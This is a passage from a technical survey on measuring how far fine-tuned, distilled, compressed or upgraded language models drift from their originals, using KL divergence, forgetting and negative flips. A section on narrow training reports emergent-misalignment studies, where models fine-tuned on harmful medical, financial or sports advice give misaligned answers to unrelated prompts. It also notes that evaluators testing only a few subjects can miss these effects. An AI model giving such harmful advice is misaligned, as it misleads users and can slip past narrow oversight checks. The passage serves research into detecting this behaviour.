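The penalty recovered most of the loss in one model and little in two others, and the Llama model did worse with it. It also reduced how much all four models learned. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) had more success by combining a KL penalty with replay, which mixes text similar to the model's earlier training data into the new data. The combination almost eliminated forgetting and mildly reduced learning. Replay may help because the model then has to stay close to the original on ordinary text as well as on the new documents.

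Measuring KL on the old tasks guarantees a limit on how much the average score there can change, though usually a weak one. *TMS* (2026) and *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) both derive this limit from Pinsker's inequality. For scores between 0 and 1, the average can't change by more than √(KL/2), where KL is measured over whole replies. At 0.001 nats per token, a 100-token reply has a KL of 0.1, so the score can fall by at most 22 points. At 0.02 nats per token, the limit is 100 points, the score's full range. The guarantee also doesn't apply to KL measured on the new task, so it doesn't explain Shenfeld and colleagues' result.

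### Narrow training, broad effects

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change a model's behaviour on subjects the training data never mentioned. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model trained on bad advice in one area starts giving harmful answers in many others. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined three models trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance or sports. On 168 prompts outside those subjects, 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their replies were misaligned.

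A change this large can occur with very little KL divergence. Suppose the original model gives misaligned replies 1% of the time and the fine-tuned model 27%. By the formula from *Denser ≠ Better*, with aligned replies counted as successes, the smallest KL consistent with this change is 0.27 nats per reply. Over a 200-token reply, that averages 0.0013 nats per token, about the same as an 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B. Real fine-tuning also changes wording and style, so the actual KL would probably be higher. But this minimum already assumes that the evaluator measures KL only on the affected prompts, and averaging over other text would dilute the change further.

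The same study measured how much fine-tuning raised the log-likelihood of a fixed misaligned reply relative to a paired aligned one, which, unlike KL, shows the direction of a change. On ten held-out validation pairs, the average shift was 0.290, 0.296 and 0.290 for the three models, and nine of the ten pairs shifted towards misalignment in each. The shifts were nearly equal, although the finance model gave misaligned replies noticeably more often than the others. Ten pairs are too few to say much about that, and the medical model wrote all the replies in the pairs, so they may not represent what the other two would write.

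*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that broad misalignment after narrow training varied from question to question, and that the model's activations before that training partly predicted the misalignment scores. An evaluator who tests only a few subjects could therefore miss the worst side effects.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares each fine-tuned model with its original and with a control model trained on matched harmless data, on eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. It reports capability, coherence and refusal separately. Like the 8-bit copy in Kaya's refusal tests, the control provides a baseline, in this case for how much behaviour changes when a model merely learns something new. The same control would make KL figures easier to interpret, since two fine-tuned models may have the same KL divergence from the original even if only one of them gives harmful advice.

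### Does a good student agree with its teacher?

A distilled student can score well without closely copying its teacher. Stanton and colleagues showed this in 2021, mostly with image classifiers. They found that large differences often remained even when the student had the capacity to match the teacher perfectly, and traced much of this to the difficulty of optimising the student. Students that matched their teachers more closely weren't always more accurate.

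Their results suggest reporting accuracy and agreement separately. Distillation usually minimises KL directly, so a low KL on the training text shows that the training worked on that text. It doesn't show that the student behaves like the teacher on other text.

A student should also be closer to its teacher than an ordinary model of the same size is. Kishino and colleagues' figures for Pythia give a rough baseline. Without any distillation, the 2.8-billion-parameter model was 0.21 bits per byte from the 6.9-billion one, the 1.4-billion model 0.57 and the 410-million model 1.7. Much of this similarity comes from the data, which was the same for all sizes. Stanton and colleagues' control with an unrelated teacher follows the same reasoning as this comparison.

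The relation between total variation and token flips may also hold for distilled models. In Felicio's tests of speculative decoding, it held equally well for smaller models from the same family and for compressed copies, so it doesn't depend entirely on rounding noise. But a student trained directly to match its teacher's probabilities could behave differently.

Newer work on language models often uses distillation to limit change. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* uses the original model as its own teacher. The teacher sees part of a new document, and the student learns to match the teacher's predictions for the rest without seeing that part. At the highest learning rate, Qwen 2.5 7B lost 8.4 points on instruction following with this method and 14.9 with ordinary fine-tuning, and it learned more of the new facts with distillation.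 In Shenfeld and colleagues' small-network experiment, a second network trained on the outputs of one that had gone through RL forgot as little as the first. How much a student forgets therefore seems to depend more on which answers it learns than on the training method.

Training on a teacher's answers can also change a student's behavior substantially. In Chen and colleagues' table, the small Llama model lost 26.2 points on other tasks after learning instruction following from the 70-billion-parameter model's replies, but only 6.9 after learning from its own. An evaluation of a distilled model may therefore need to measure its distance from both the teacher and the original student.

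### Models with different tokenizers

Top-token agreement and per-token KL require both models to split text into tokens the same way, and models from different families usually don't. One tokenizer may treat "melting" as a single token while another splits it into "melt" and "ing". The first model then assigns a probability to "melting" and the second to "melt", so KL can't be calculated directly because the two distributions cover different sets of tokens. Later tokens don't line up by position either. For this reason, Fehlauer and colleagues compared only models from one family.

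The probabilities that two models give a whole text can still be compared when the models split it into different numbers of tokens. Suppose the first model gives "melting" a probability of 0.25 as a single token. The second gives "melt" 0.5 and then "ing" 0.4, so the word gets 0.2. The log ratio is ln(0.25/0.2), or 0.22 nats. Dividing each model's loss in bits by the word's seven bytes gives 0.29 bits per byte for the first model and 0.33 for the second. Perplexity per token would be misleading here, because it is lower for the second model (2.2, against 4.0 for the first) even though the first predicted the word better.

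Kishino and colleagues' method works across model families because it uses only these whole-text probabilities. But it can't show where in a text two models disagree, and its estimates seem unreliable for small differences. Fehlauer and colleagues mention another approach, which converts each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte or word. This makes it possible again to compare the models position by position, but it takes extra computation because several tokens can begin with the same byte and one word can span several tokens.

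The simplest solution is to compare the models' answers, since counting answer flips and judging replies don't require a shared vocabulary. Distillation can also use text alone, as when Chen and colleagues trained Qwen models on replies from a Llama model.

### Losses after an upgrade

When a developer replaces a model with a better one, users may notice the answers that got worse more than the average improvement. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) used the term "negative flips" for inputs that the old model classified correctly and the new one doesn't. These are the losses defined earlier, with the old model as the original.

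Suppose accuracy rises from 75% to 80%. If the new model keeps every right answer, there are no losses. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the new model gets 20% of the old model's right answers wrong. In a test with 1,000 questions, that is 150 right answers lost, against 200 wrong answers corrected. The upgrade would easily pass McNemar's test for harm because the gains outnumber the losses, but a customer who relied on one of the 150 lost answers would still see a failure.

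A developer can't measure top-token agreement if an upgrade changes the tokenizer, as the move from Llama 2 to Llama 3 did, but can still count negative flips between any two versions.

Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips by training the new model to stay close to the old one, with extra weight on examples the old model got right. Ordinary distillation doesn't favor those examples, so it also encourages the new model to copy old mistakes. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) also found negative flips in language models adapted to a particular task. When the underlying model changed, previously correct answers became wrong, even if the task training stayed the same. An additional adapter, trained for compatibility with the old version, reduced negative flips by up to 40%, for instance in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

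Some negative flips would occur even without an upgrade, because retraining the same model from a different random seed also changes answers. A developer with the budget could train the old version twice and count the negative flips between the two runs. If the negative flip rate is 15% after an upgrade and 12% with only a new seed, most of the upgrade's negative flips probably have little to do with the new design or data.
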